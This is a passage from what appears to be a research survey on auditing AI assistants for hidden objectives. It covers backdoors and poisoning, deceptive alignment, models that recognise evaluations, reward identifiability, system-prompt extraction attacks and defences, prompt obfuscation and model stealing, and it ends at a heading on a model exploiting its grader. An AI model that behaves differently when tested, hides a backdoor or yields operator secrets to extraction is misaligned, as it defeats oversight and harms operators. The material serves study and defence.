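*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only tamper with the labels in the training data can't install anything like this. A training procedure that installs a rule from labelled examples also learns the rule from them. A defender with equally many examples can run the same procedure, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install.

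Kaneko tested this on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One kind of rule depended on the number in a single secret position. The backdoored models followed it on new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recognised the triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other kind depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both sets of models scored about 50%, which is chance. Here the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

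The argument applies to a shop that fine-tunes its assistant on labelled conversations, but not to one that edits the weights directly or attaches separate code. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which may be the hardest thing to get. Kaneko tried to obtain them from the backdoored model with an existing search method. When a trigger required several phrases at once, the search worked for up to eight phrases, but most runs failed at ten.

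### Correcting answers without detecting anything

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) aim to remove a hidden rule without trying to detect its trigger. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results, in which u cancels out. Each step is wrong about 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes errors very rare.

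The same idea works for some models. Suppose the shop buys a model that scores kettles on n numerical features, honest scores are close to a weighted sum of those features, and the seller has secretly raised the score of one kettle. To estimate that kettle's honest score, the shop generates two random sets of features that lie on a straight line with the kettle's own, has the model score both, and extrapolates along the line. It does this several times and takes the median. Each set, taken alone, looks like any other random input, and the seller can't have corrupted the scores of many such inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate.

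The number of questions doesn't grow with n, while the number of examples needed to learn the weights from scratch grows at least in proportion to n. But extrapolation magnifies small errors, by a factor of up to about 20n in the basic version.

For rules over yes/no features, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reuse Kushilevitz and Mansour's method. They query the suspect model to find which patterns have large weights, then estimate those weights from fresh, correctly labelled examples. If the true rule has no small nonzero weights and the suspect model is accurate enough, the attacker can't change which patterns are found, so the corrected model is practically the same whatever the attacker did.

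This defence works even when the attacker chooses the trigger, which the voting defence isn't guaranteed to do, and it needs only black-box access. But the defender has to know that the correct answers have a suitable structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that for functions with no structure, correcting a model can take about as many examples as learning from scratch. Nobody has shown that good advice about kettles, given in ordinary language, has the structure these methods need.

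Free text is also a problem for any defence that compares answers. Disagreement between two models proves that one is wrong only if there is a single correct answer, as Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) point out in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, which studies inputs designed to fool models rather than backdoors. An honest assistant that recommends the brand to 20% of customers at random would fail the vote whenever it named the brand, because most copies would have named something else. The Alignment Research Center suggests reading a model's output one bit at a time and ignoring unimportant differences such as phrasing, which would help with wording but not with a choice between two equally good kettles.

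### Hidden objectives and triggers that are not random

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well while it detects signs of training and behaves differently when those signs are missing. In the analogy, ordinary training corresponds to the attacker, f to a model that behaves well everywhere, f* to the deceptive model, and x* to an input on which that model stops cooperating.

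The Alignment Research Center argues that ε is probably small enough for the theorem to apply. If the two models differed more often than about 1/VC, the bad behaviour would show up frequently during training, and training would remove it. This assumes that developers increase training data in proportion to the number of parameters.

Even so, the center doubts that the voting defence would work. A deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about its situation, so it is not drawn at random. Copies trained from scratch might also develop the same hidden objective for the same reasons, and they would then agree with the model they are supposed to check.

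With d = 100, the theorem guarantees nothing better than a coin toss against a rule with a trigger as broad as the shop's rule about gift-buyers, which acts in one conversation in 200. Testing in advance with 600 typical conversations is more promising for such a rule. A constant bias is even harder for this defence to catch, because it appears in all the samples. Every copy learns it as normal behaviour, so the vote never detects it.

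The obfuscation result may matter here too because, as the center notes, most trained networks are already largely unreadable to the people who study them, although nobody expects training to produce a punctured key. But in the circuit construction, a defender who had the original key K could compute the correct output at x* and catch the backdoor immediately. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, concludes that defenders should examine the training data and the model during training to see when a backdoor appears. A developer can do this for its own models, but an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights cannot.

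## Why behaviour may not settle what the objective is

An auditor who has worked out the shop's whole rule, including its triggers, may still not know whether the rule is meant to earn a commission or to clear old stock. Both objectives lead to the same recommendations as long as all of the brand's kettles are old stock.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour. Researchers usually write the objective as a reward function R, which gives a number to every step the agent takes. In each step, the agent starts in a state s, such as a point in a conversation, takes an action a and arrives in a new state s′. It tries to collect as much reward as it can, but a reward t steps later counts for only γᵗ of its value, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects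 the most discounted reward possible on average.

Suppose the auditor knows the assistant's policy perfectly, along with the discount factor γ and what each action leads to. This is much more than any real auditor knows, but it may still not be enough to determine the reward.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the key difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that many different reward functions make the observed policy optimal. A constant reward function is one example, because any behaviour is optimal if every action gets the same reward. Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier papers often used this example to show that the problem has no unique answer. Another function that always fits gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually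 does and 0 for everything else.

These two rewards are easy to dismiss because they explain nothing. Other alternatives look like real objectives. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a method for producing them that is now called potential shaping. It starts with any function Φ that gives each state a number, with 0 for the state in which the conversation is over. The new reward is

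R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a conversation with the shop's assistant has three states: start, comparison and end. At the start, the assistant can recommend the brand at once or compare several kettles first. After comparing, it recommends either the brand or a rival. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(start) = 2 and Φ(comparison) = 20.

| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
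|---|---|---|---|
| Start to end, recommending the brand at once | 8 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 6 |
| Start to comparison | 0 | 18 − 2 = 16 | 16 |
| Comparison to end, recommending the brand | 10 | 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 |
| Comparison to end, recommending a rival | 6 | 0 − 20 = −20 | −14 |

Under the original reward, recommending the brand at once is worth 8, and comparing first is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under the new reward, the two plans are worth 6 and 16 + 0.9 × (−10) = 7. Both totals fall by 2, so comparing first and then recommending the brand is still the best plan. The assistant gains an extra 18 when it enters the comparison and loses 20 when it leaves, but the loss comes one step later and is discounted to 18. The gain and loss cancel, leaving only −Φ(start), which is the same for every plan.

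The two columns of rewards suggest very different motives. In the first, the assistant earns its reward by selling the brand. In the second, it earns its reward by comparing kettles, and every recommendation after that reduces the reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes that keep the best policy the same in every environment. In a particular environment, many other changes also keep it the same. For example, the original reward for recommending a rival could be any number below 10. The assistant's best policy would be the same at 9.9, where it would be almost indifferent between the brands, as at −1,000, where it would have a very strong reason never to name the rival.

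### What each kind of evidence leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which differences between rewards an observer could detect from an unlimited amount of each common kind of data.

| Evidence | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|
| Which actions are optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
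| How often a noisy agent takes each action | Shaping, and how a reward is divided among chance outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole conversations | Shaping that gives every starting state the same Φ, and rewards for steps that no conversation reaches |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

The noisy agent in the second row makes mistakes, but worse ones less often. In one standard model, an action's probability is proportional to e^(βA), where A is the action's value minus the best action's value, and β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. With β = 1, the assistant in the example compares kettles first 73% of the time, and then recommends the brand over the rival 98% of the time. If the rival's reward were 9.9, the second figure would fall to about 52%, so the auditor could tell the two cases apart. Shaping would change neither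 figure, because it doesn't change the gaps in value between actions.

The same row mentions chance outcomes. If exactly half of customers follow the assistant's recommendation, a reward of 10 for each sale and a reward of 10 for each customer who leaves without buying both average 5 per customer, so they have the same effect on the assistant's choices.

Comparisons between conversations reveal more about an objective than behaviour does, and a judge who makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. A perfect judge's choices give only a ranking, but if a judge errs more often when two conversations are close in quality, the error rate also shows how far apart they are. This requires many repeated comparisons and errors that follow exactly the assumed pattern. In an audit, the judge would also have to be the system itself, which might not answer honestly if it had a hidden objective.

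Much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if the agent is noisy in the assumed way and the environment stays the same, all the rewards that fit its behaviour rank every possible policy in the same order. Rewards inferred only from optimal behaviour share the same best policy but can rank all the others differently. An auditor who has only seen the assistant's first choice therefore can't tell what it would do if the brand sold out.

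### An agent that may be bad at pursuing its goal

These results assume that the auditor knows how well the agent pursues its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wrote about machines that learn what people want, but their argument applies to any agent.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes an agent by a planner p and a reward function R. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R). Any reward function fits any policy, because p could be a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π.

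A second construction reverses the objective. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

An assistant whose objective is to sell a particular brand, and who always picks the best action for that objective, would give the same answers in every conversation as one whose objective is to prevent those sales but who always picks the worst action for preventing them. Testing the two in more environments wouldn't show which objective each one has.

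The second description seems absurd, and the usual way to reject absurd explanations is to prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. By this measure, the two assistants are about equally simple. The first program looks for the highest score and counts a sale as +1, and the second looks for the lowest score and counts a sale as −1. In any reasonable programming language, their lengths differ by at most a small constant.

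Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that pairs which explain nothing, such as a reward of zero with a planner that just follows π, are among the simplest. They conjectured that the pair people would consider correct for a human is much more complex. That pair has to specify every bias precisely, including how much irrelevant numbers affect what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational.

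This part of the argument is weaker. An explanation can be very complicated and still be the simplest one that produces the behaviour. The same reasoning would cast doubt on physics, where someone could replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists everything that happens. But the reversed objective doesn't depend on the conjecture, and simplicity still gives no good reason to reject that objective.

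Customers have no reason to care which of the two assistants they are talking to, but the difference matters to someone who wants to change the system. If a developer corrected the second assistant's "mistakes", that assistant would start steering customers away from the brand.

### Assumptions about rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which can't be learned from observation. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. For example, someone who sees a man run for a bus and miss it assumes he wanted to catch it.

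An auditor of an AI system can make a fairly modest assumption of this kind, that the system is about as competent at pursuing any hidden goal as it is at pursuing stated ones. The auditor can test its competence at stated goals by giving it tasks. These tests can't prove the assumption, since a planner could in principle pursue stated goals well and choose actions that work against a hidden one, but nobody has a particular reason to expect that.

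Assuming that the agent is competent is too vague for the mathematics, which requires an exact model of how the agent chooses actions. Skalse and Abate asked how wrong this model can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. An auditor who uses the noisy model above can be wrong about β and still rank all policies correctly, but can't safely be wrong about anything else. If the auditor needs only the best policy, much larger errors are safe, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. An auditor who assumes perfect behaviour has no margin for error. In every case, being wrong about the discount factor or the effects of actions can make the inferred reward unreliable.

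### Watching the agent in a second environment

An auditor who is willing to assume a particular kind of noisy rationality can narrow the set much further by changing the situation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices random. λ sets the size of the bonus. Such an agent takes every action with some probability, and the rewards that fit its policy π are exactly those of the form

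f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v(s′) after taking a in s)

Here v(s) is the total future value of being in state s, and the auditor can choose it freely. With 100 states and five actions in each, there are 500 rewards to find. The policy gives only 400 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 100 numbers needed to determine the rewards are the values of v.

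It is hard to infer the objective from behaviour because a choice reflects both its immediate reward and the value of what comes later. Changing the discount factor γ alters the balance between them. If γ is 0.5 in the three-state example, comparing first is worth only 5 under the original reward, while recommending the brand at once is worth 8, so the assistant should recommend it at once. Under the shaped reward, comparing first is worth 16 − 5 = 11 and recommending at once is worth 6, so the assistant should still compare. Observing the assistant at γ = 0.5 can therefore distinguish the two rewards, which no amount of observation at γ = 0.9 could do.

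An auditor can rarely set an AI system's discount factor, but can often change what its actions lead to. Suppose half the customers leave as soon as the assistant starts comparing kettles. Comparing is then worth 4.5 under the original reward, which is less than 8, and 11.5 under the shaped one, which is more than 6, so the two versions now behave differently. This works only if the assistant receives the 16 whether or not the customer stays, as it would in Cao and colleagues' setup, where rewards depend on states and actions, not on outcomes. If the assistant's reward followed the shaping formula for each outcome separately, the two versions would still behave alike.

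Cao and colleagues prove that observations from two environments determine the reward up to an added constant, provided that the reward is the same in both and the environments differ in a suitable way. Roughly, the actions must have sufficiently varied effects on what happens next. The three-state example is too simple to meet this condition. Each conversation passes through the start only once, so the auditor can't detect a bonus that both opening actions share. Such a bonus also has no effect on behaviour.

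A deadline can replace a second environment as a way to identify an agent's rewards. At the last step the agent has no future to consider, so its choices reflect only immediate rewards. Its earlier choices then show how it values different states. Kim and colleagues used this to identify rewards in some deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments with randomness.

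How much behaviour reveals about a reward also depends on the environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. A reward learned in the first works in both, but one learned in the second can fail in the first, even with unlimited feedback. However, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that behaviour in sufficiently different environments can guarantee that the learned reward works in new ones, even if the reward isn't fully identified.

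### Objectives that part ways later

If two objectives lead to the same behaviour in every situation that could arise, the difference between them can't affect any user. The practical danger comes from objectives that lead to the same behaviour in every situation the auditor has tested but to different behaviour in one that comes up later.

In the worst case, a tiny change in the environment can make a hidden reward matter. Suppose half of customers buy the recommended kettle, and the assistant's reward secretly includes 1 million for each sale and minus 1 million for each customer who doesn't buy. The two cancel out on average, so the auditor sees no effect. If the share of buyers rises to 51%, the average becomes 20,000, which is far larger than any other reward in the example. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in what actions lead to, however small, two rewards that fitted the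 same behaviour can be as far apart as their measure allows. The same is true of almost any change in the discount factor. This is consistent with the result of Cao and colleagues because their observer watches the agent in both environments, while the observer here sees only the first and has to predict what happens in the second.

Nobody would expect a real assistant to have such a finely balanced reward. Ordinary objectives that lead to the same behaviour in one situation can lead to different behaviour in another, usually in ways that an auditor can anticipate. If the auditor suspects that the assistant is recommending a brand's kettles either to earn a commission or to clear old stock, they can test this by giving it a stock list in which that brand's kettles are new and a rival's are old. The assistant should switch to the rival if it is clearing old stock, but not if it is earning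 a commission. For this test, the auditor needs a list of possible objectives and some control over what the assistant is told. A customer who can only chat with the finished product cannot change the stock list.

Without a list of suspected objectives, the auditor has to predict behaviour from a set of rewards that all fit what has been observed. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* that these rewards may lead to different policies in a new setting, so the observer needs a criterion for choosing one. They propose a kind of average. An average may be sensible for imitating the agent, but it could hide the possibility that most worries an auditor.

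Objectives are hardest to tell apart when the system's behaviour depends on whether it is being tested, as in deceptive alignment. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if a system can recognise evaluations, good behaviour in any finite number of them doesn't uniquely identify its objective. It also describes how ordinary training on examples can produce a model that behaves differently under evaluation. Testing in a second environment helps only if the system can't tell that it is another test.

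## Experiments that recover prompts and copy tuned models

A competitor could clone the kettle assistant using only its system prompt, without knowing its objective. They could get the prompt through a chat window either by persuading the model to repeat it or by asking ordinary questions and working out from the answers what the prompt probably contains.

Persuading a model to reveal its secret prompt relies on the model disobeying its instructions, so better training could in principle prevent it. Inferring the prompt from the model's answers works even if the model obeys perfectly, because a prompt that changes the answers leaves evidence in them. The theory of learning from queries describes this second kind of leak.

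### Persuading a model to repeat its prompt

*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes most successful extractions to language models following instructions. A user's request to see the prompt is one such instruction. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) explain in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that a model receives the operator's and user's text as a single stream. Developers can train the model to give the operator priority, but its design doesn't separate the two.

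Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, automated the process of getting models to reveal their prompts. Their AI agent, JustAsk, makes up to 20 attempts on each model and chooses among 28 techniques, half of which need several messages. Structural techniques put the request in an unusual form that the model's safety training didn't cover, while persuasive ones exploit the conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to be discreet. The agent favours techniques that have already worked on the same model, but also gives extra weight to those it has rarely tried.

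The researchers counted the prompts of all 41 models they tested as extracted, 33 of them after a single request. They also ran a controlled test on four models whose prompts they had written. They converted each extracted text and the true prompt into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compared the two lists. The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction.

| Model | No defence | Told not to reveal the prompt | Warned about specific techniques |
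|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average score by 6.0%, though Claude's score rose slightly. Describing the attack techniques in the prompt lowered the average by 18.4%.

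Earlier studies disagree about whether such instructions work. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) calls them inadequate after extracting prompts from products including Claude and Bing Chat, while the 2025 study found them effective. Part of the reason may be that the 2025 study used hand-written attacks and aimed for the exact text, whereas JustAsk adapts to each model and gets credit for a paraphrase, which a model can give even when it refuses to recite its prompt.

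The techniques may also matter less than the headline result suggests. On Claude Sonnet 4, a plain request with no technique scored 0.801, no matter how many times the agent repeated it. JustAsk scored 0.756 after three attempts and 0.889 after ten.

### When agreement is mistaken for accuracy

For most of the 41 models, Zheng and colleagues had no true prompt to compare with the extracted text. They instead measured how similar the extracted texts were when the agent repeated a technique and when it used a different one, and averaged the two scores. An average of at least 0.7 counted as success, a threshold they chose after looking at the scores. Raising the threshold to 0.80 reduces the success rate from 100% to 73.2%, and raising it to 0.85 reduces the rate to 46.3%.

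Some evidence suggests that consistency indicates accuracy. The two had a correlation of 0.94 in cases where the researchers knew the prompt. The text they extracted from Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to xAI's published prompt. The text from one component of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a similarity of 0.94 to a prompt that others had recovered from the program's files.

But all these systems had a prompt to find. JustAsk reached the 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues used the same service and supplied the system prompt themselves with each request. If JustAsk supplied none, many of its targets may have had no hidden prompt, although a provider could have added one. A model without a prompt can still give a consistent answer, because it learned how to describe itself in training.

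In a worked example by Zheng and colleagues, two answers state that the model comes from a certain company, tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, and declines harmful requests. Their similarity is 0.891, so they count as a successful extraction, but almost any chatbot could have given them.

Most of the real extractions were similar to this example. Zheng and colleagues classed 68% as generic, 29% as containing specific rules, and 2% (Grok alone) as verbatim. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer. A company is unlikely to put a competitor's name in its own prompt, so these claims probably came from training. The 100% success rate therefore shows that each model's answers about itself were fairly consistent, since the researchers acknowledge that their score measures agreement and not accuracy.

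### Planting a secret that a model cannot invent

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues avoided this problem by planting their own secret. They put a string of 16 random letters and digits in each model's system prompt and told the model never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to extract the string, and only an exact match counted. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ possible strings, so no model could produce the right one by guessing. The software also hid the string from the agent so that the agent could not carry it from one conversation to the next.

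The agent got the string from 296 of 363 models. It failed on 50, and the researchers could not test the remaining 17, so it succeeded on 86% of the models they could test. More than half of the successful attempts involved a language other than English. In one unsupervised stretch of about five and a half hours, the agent got the string from 59 models.

These results show that a model followed a user's request over its operator's order at least once, but not how often it would do so. The catalogue includes many cheap models and models tuned for role-play, so the 86% is not an estimate for leading products. The string had no stated meaning, and a model might protect something labelled as a customer's medical record more carefully. The 50 models that did not reveal the string may do so under techniques that nobody tried.

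The experiment exposes a weakness in the passphrase version of the shop's secret. An auditor can't feasibly guess the passphrase, but if the shop writes it into the system prompt, the auditor may be able to talk the model into repeating it. The proofs about undetectable backdoors don't cover this case, because they concern systems that never answer questions about their own instructions. The model can't reveal a passphrase that is checked in separate code it never sees. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues advise operators to keep secrets out of prompts and to enforce critical rules outside the model.

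### Inferring the prompt from ordinary answers

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, took the second route. They trained a small language model to read a set of answers and write the prompt that produced them. For system prompts, they trained it on 25,000 artificial prompts, each paired with answers from GPT-3.5. To recover a new prompt, the method sends four ordinary requests, such as asking the assistant to describe itself and suggest ways to use it. Each request asks for 16 short items, which gives 64 answers to work from.

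| Hidden prompts | Similarity of meaning (maximum 100) | Word overlap (maximum 100) | Judged likely to produce similar answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, like the training data | 98.1 | 36.8 | 99.0% |
| Real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store | 89.9 | 6.4 | 65.5% |
| Role descriptions from a public collection | 83.9 | 2.1 | 77.2% |

Another language model, GPT-4o, made the judgements in the last column. The second row is the most relevant to operators, though it covers only 29 prompts. The method recovered very little of their wording, but for about two thirds of them it produced a prompt that GPT-4o rated as likely to work similarly.

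Hiding the logits does not prevent prompt recovery. In a test on users' prompts, the new method used just two text answers and recovered prompts closer in meaning to the originals than those from an earlier method that needs logits. The recovery model also worked on answers from other language models, including GPT-4, without further training.

The similarity score can be misleading. In one test, the hidden prompts averaged 433 tokens and the recovered ones only 204, yet the similarity score was a near-perfect 97.4. If the shop's instruction to favour one brand is a single sentence in a long prompt, an attacker could miss it and still report excellent results. JustAsk uses a similar score, so the same caution applies to its results.

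In the tests on users' prompts, using 256 answers instead of 64 helped little. Word overlap rose only from 56.8 to 57.7, and similarity of meaning fell slightly. The recovery model may have been unable to use the extra answers because it had trained on sets of 64. The answers themselves may also limit recovery, since different prompts can produce the same ones.

Zhang and colleagues describe a case where their method fails. A prompt tells the assistant to act as a historian, but to become a technology forecaster if the user types a certain keyword. Someone who doesn't know the keyword recovers only the instruction to act as a historian. The method would miss the shop's passphrase for the same reason. It would probably miss the rule about gift-buyers too, since none of the four requests is for a kettle recommendation.

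The method mostly recovers information that the operator wants customers to know. According to *PromptKeeper* (2024), answers to ordinary questions leak system prompts because the prompts usually describe the assistant's role and limits, which ordinary users ask about.

### Testing whether a hidden instruction is present

An auditor who can't recover a prompt may still be able to show that one exists. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare a company's service with a trusted copy of the model it claims to run. The test has four steps:

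1. It sends 100 ordinary questions to the service and collects one answer to each.
2. It asks the trusted copy each question 100 times.
3. It scores every answer by how unexpected its words are to the trusted copy.
4. It finds where the service's answer ranks among the copy's 100 answers to the same question.

If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answers are equally likely to rank anywhere, so one answer near the top doesn't show a difference. But if half of the 100 answers rank in the top tenth, the service is almost certainly using a different model or different settings.

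Zhu and colleagues added hidden system prompts that told two models to ignore their safety rules. They varied the share of requests that received the hidden prompt from none to all. Averaged over these shares, the test raised the alarm between 86% and 90% of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned two models with five passes through 500 examples, and the test detected a change during the first pass, whether the examples were harmful or harmless.

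The test by Zhu and colleagues shows only that the service differs in some way from the trusted copy. An auditor who suspects a particular prompt could give it to the trusted copy and run the test again. If the difference disappears, the service is probably using that prompt or one with the same effect. Chen and colleagues' test for copied prompts serves a similar purpose. But an auditor needs the model's weights to run Zhu and colleagues' test, which rules out most leading commercial models.

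The test can also flag innocent differences. It flagged two companies' versions of a small Llama model in over 96% of trials, and nothing suggests that either company was hiding an instruction. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the observation that honest companies serve the same model in many legitimate ways. Their test stayed within its limit for false alarms on all 26 unmodified honest services. With a few hundred requests, which cost less than a dollar in total, it could detect a service that secretly used another model for 10% of its answers.

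A narrow rule is harder to detect. If the shop's rule acts in one conversation in 200, there is only a 39% chance that 100 typical conversations include a triggered answer, and one odd answer would barely affect the result. In practice the rule might be easier to detect than this suggests, because extra text in a prompt can slightly change a model's answers to unrelated questions. A fine-tuned rule can have fewer of these side effects, as it did in Lamerton and Roger's politically loyal models.

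### Filters and disguised prompts

Operators can try to block extraction by screening questions. AdvGuard, the system in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), first uses a classifier to check each incoming question for signs of extraction. Its designers expect this stage to catch naive attempts. But Zhang and colleagues' method needs only ordinary questions, such as what the assistant is for, and the classifier can't reasonably block customers who ask those.

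*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* reports that blocking answers in which a filter detects the prompt is not enough, because an answer can convey the same content in another form. *PromptKeeper* also looks for subtler traces of the prompt. If it finds any, it discards the answer and generates a new one with a dummy prompt. The new answer can't leak the real prompt, but it also doesn't follow the real prompt's rules, because the real prompt had no part in producing it. If the shop treated every sign of brand preference as a leak, replacing those answers would remove the preference it wanted to hide.

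Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, accept that prompts will leak and try to make the leaked text useless. They start from a random prompt s′ and adjust it to minimise

Σ_u ℓ(s, s′, u)

Here s is the original prompt, u runs over a set of users' questions, and ℓ measures how differently the model answers u under the two prompts. The experiment used 640 questions to find s′ and another 160 to test it.

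In the first version, s′ consists of ordinary tokens. The model's answers to it had a word overlap of 33 with its answers to the original prompt, compared with 18 for answers given without the instructions. Because the model's answers are partly random, even a perfect disguise would score below 100. Two runs of the original prompt scored only 37.

This version kept the prompt's function but didn't hide its meaning. An instruction to reply with a pirate accent turned into a jumble that still contained the words "Speak pirate tone". When the researchers pushed the search towards less readable prompts, the answers became less like those from the original prompt. They concluded that the behaviour disappears unless the prompt contains information about it.

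A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. For the second version, Pape and colleagues adjusted those numbers directly. The resulting lists match no token in the model's vocabulary, so there are no words to read. Answers from this version had a word overlap of 40 with the original prompt's answers, slightly higher than the original's answers had with each other. The researchers tried three ways to recover the original text. Two generally failed, including the only one that relied on queries alone. The third needed both the model's weights and the disguised prompt, and it recovered individual words but no meaningful sentences. This is good evidence that the original text is hard to recover, but not proof, since a better attack may exist. Only operators who can feed such numbers into the model can use this method, and most customers of a commercial AI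 company can't.

A disguise of this kind can't protect the rule. The search succeeds only if the disguised prompt gives the same answers as the original, so a competitor who asks both versions the same questions gets the same evidence. Zhang and colleagues' inference method would therefore produce roughly the same guess from either version. Zheng and colleagues describe ProxyPrompt (2025) as rewriting a prompt to conceal its wording while keeping its function, so it has the same limit. A disguise does protect an operator who is mainly worried about embarrassing wording, but it does very little to keep competitors from reproducing the product.

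The disguise could accidentally delete a secret. If the shop builds s′ from 640 typical customer questions, the rule about gift-buyers would affect about three of them, and the passphrase would affect none. Nothing in the formula would preserve the passphrase rule, and the shop might not notice its loss. The same could happen to a safety instruction that rarely applies.

### Copying a tuned model

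A fine-tuned policy has no text to recite, so a competitor has to copy either the model's weights or its behaviour.

Some weights can leak through an interface that returns logits. A model's last layer multiplies an internal list of d numbers, h, by a matrix W to produce one score for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = Wh

Suppose there are 100,000 tokens and d is 4,000. Each answer then contains 100,000 scores, but they can vary in only 4,000 independent ways. After slightly more than 4,000 varied queries, further answers are combinations of earlier ones. The number of queries needed to reach this point gives d, and the collected answers determine W, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. Carlini and colleagues used this pattern in *Stealing part of a production language model* (2024) to extract the final layer of commercial models. The pattern is an exact property of a single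 layer, unlike the low logit rank of whole models, which is approximate and concerns longer continuations.

The stolen layer would be of little use in cloning the kettle assistant. It turns the model's internal activity into scores for words, called logits, but the earlier layers mostly determine which kettle the model recommends. Operators can also withhold the logits, and Zhang and colleagues note that many already do.

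The alternative is imitation, in which the copier trains another model on the original's answers. Imitation can pass on traits that nobody meant to copy. In the JustAsk experiment, 11 models named the wrong developer. Five of them named OpenAI, and six of the 11 never named their real developer in any attempt. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to training data that contained outputs from other companies' models. Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone copied deliberately, because the web contains a lot of text written by chatbots.

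Pape and colleagues' disguised prompts also test imitation on a small scale, since each is fitted to examples of the behaviour it should reproduce. With 640 news articles, the disguised prompts reproduced a model's style of summarising about as closely as repeated runs of the original prompt matched each other. A competitor would find this harder, because the researchers had the same underlying model and could see its token probabilities, while a competitor may have only text from a model it can't obtain.

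Behaviour is therefore fairly easy to copy when it appears in every answer, but harder when it is rare. If a competitor collects 10,000 typical conversations with the shop's assistant, the rule about gift-buyers will affect about 50 of them. The copy might learn the rule from those 50 or treat them as noise. It may not learn some rules, like Kaneko's secret weighted sums, even from plenty of examples.

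The copy would also lack the passphrase rule. This hardly matters to a competitor, but an auditor who made a copy to examine its weights in private would not find the backdoor, even though it is still active in the original.

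## Experimental audits of models with a planted secret

A copy of a model can lack a rare rule that the original still follows, so an auditor has to search the original. To find out how often such searches succeed, researchers train a secret into a model and give the model to auditors who don't know the secret. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

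Researchers usually also train the model to deny having the secret, since many models otherwise admit it when asked. A good experiment should include some models with no secret, because if every model has one, an auditor can get a perfect score by accusing them all.

### A model that exploited its grader

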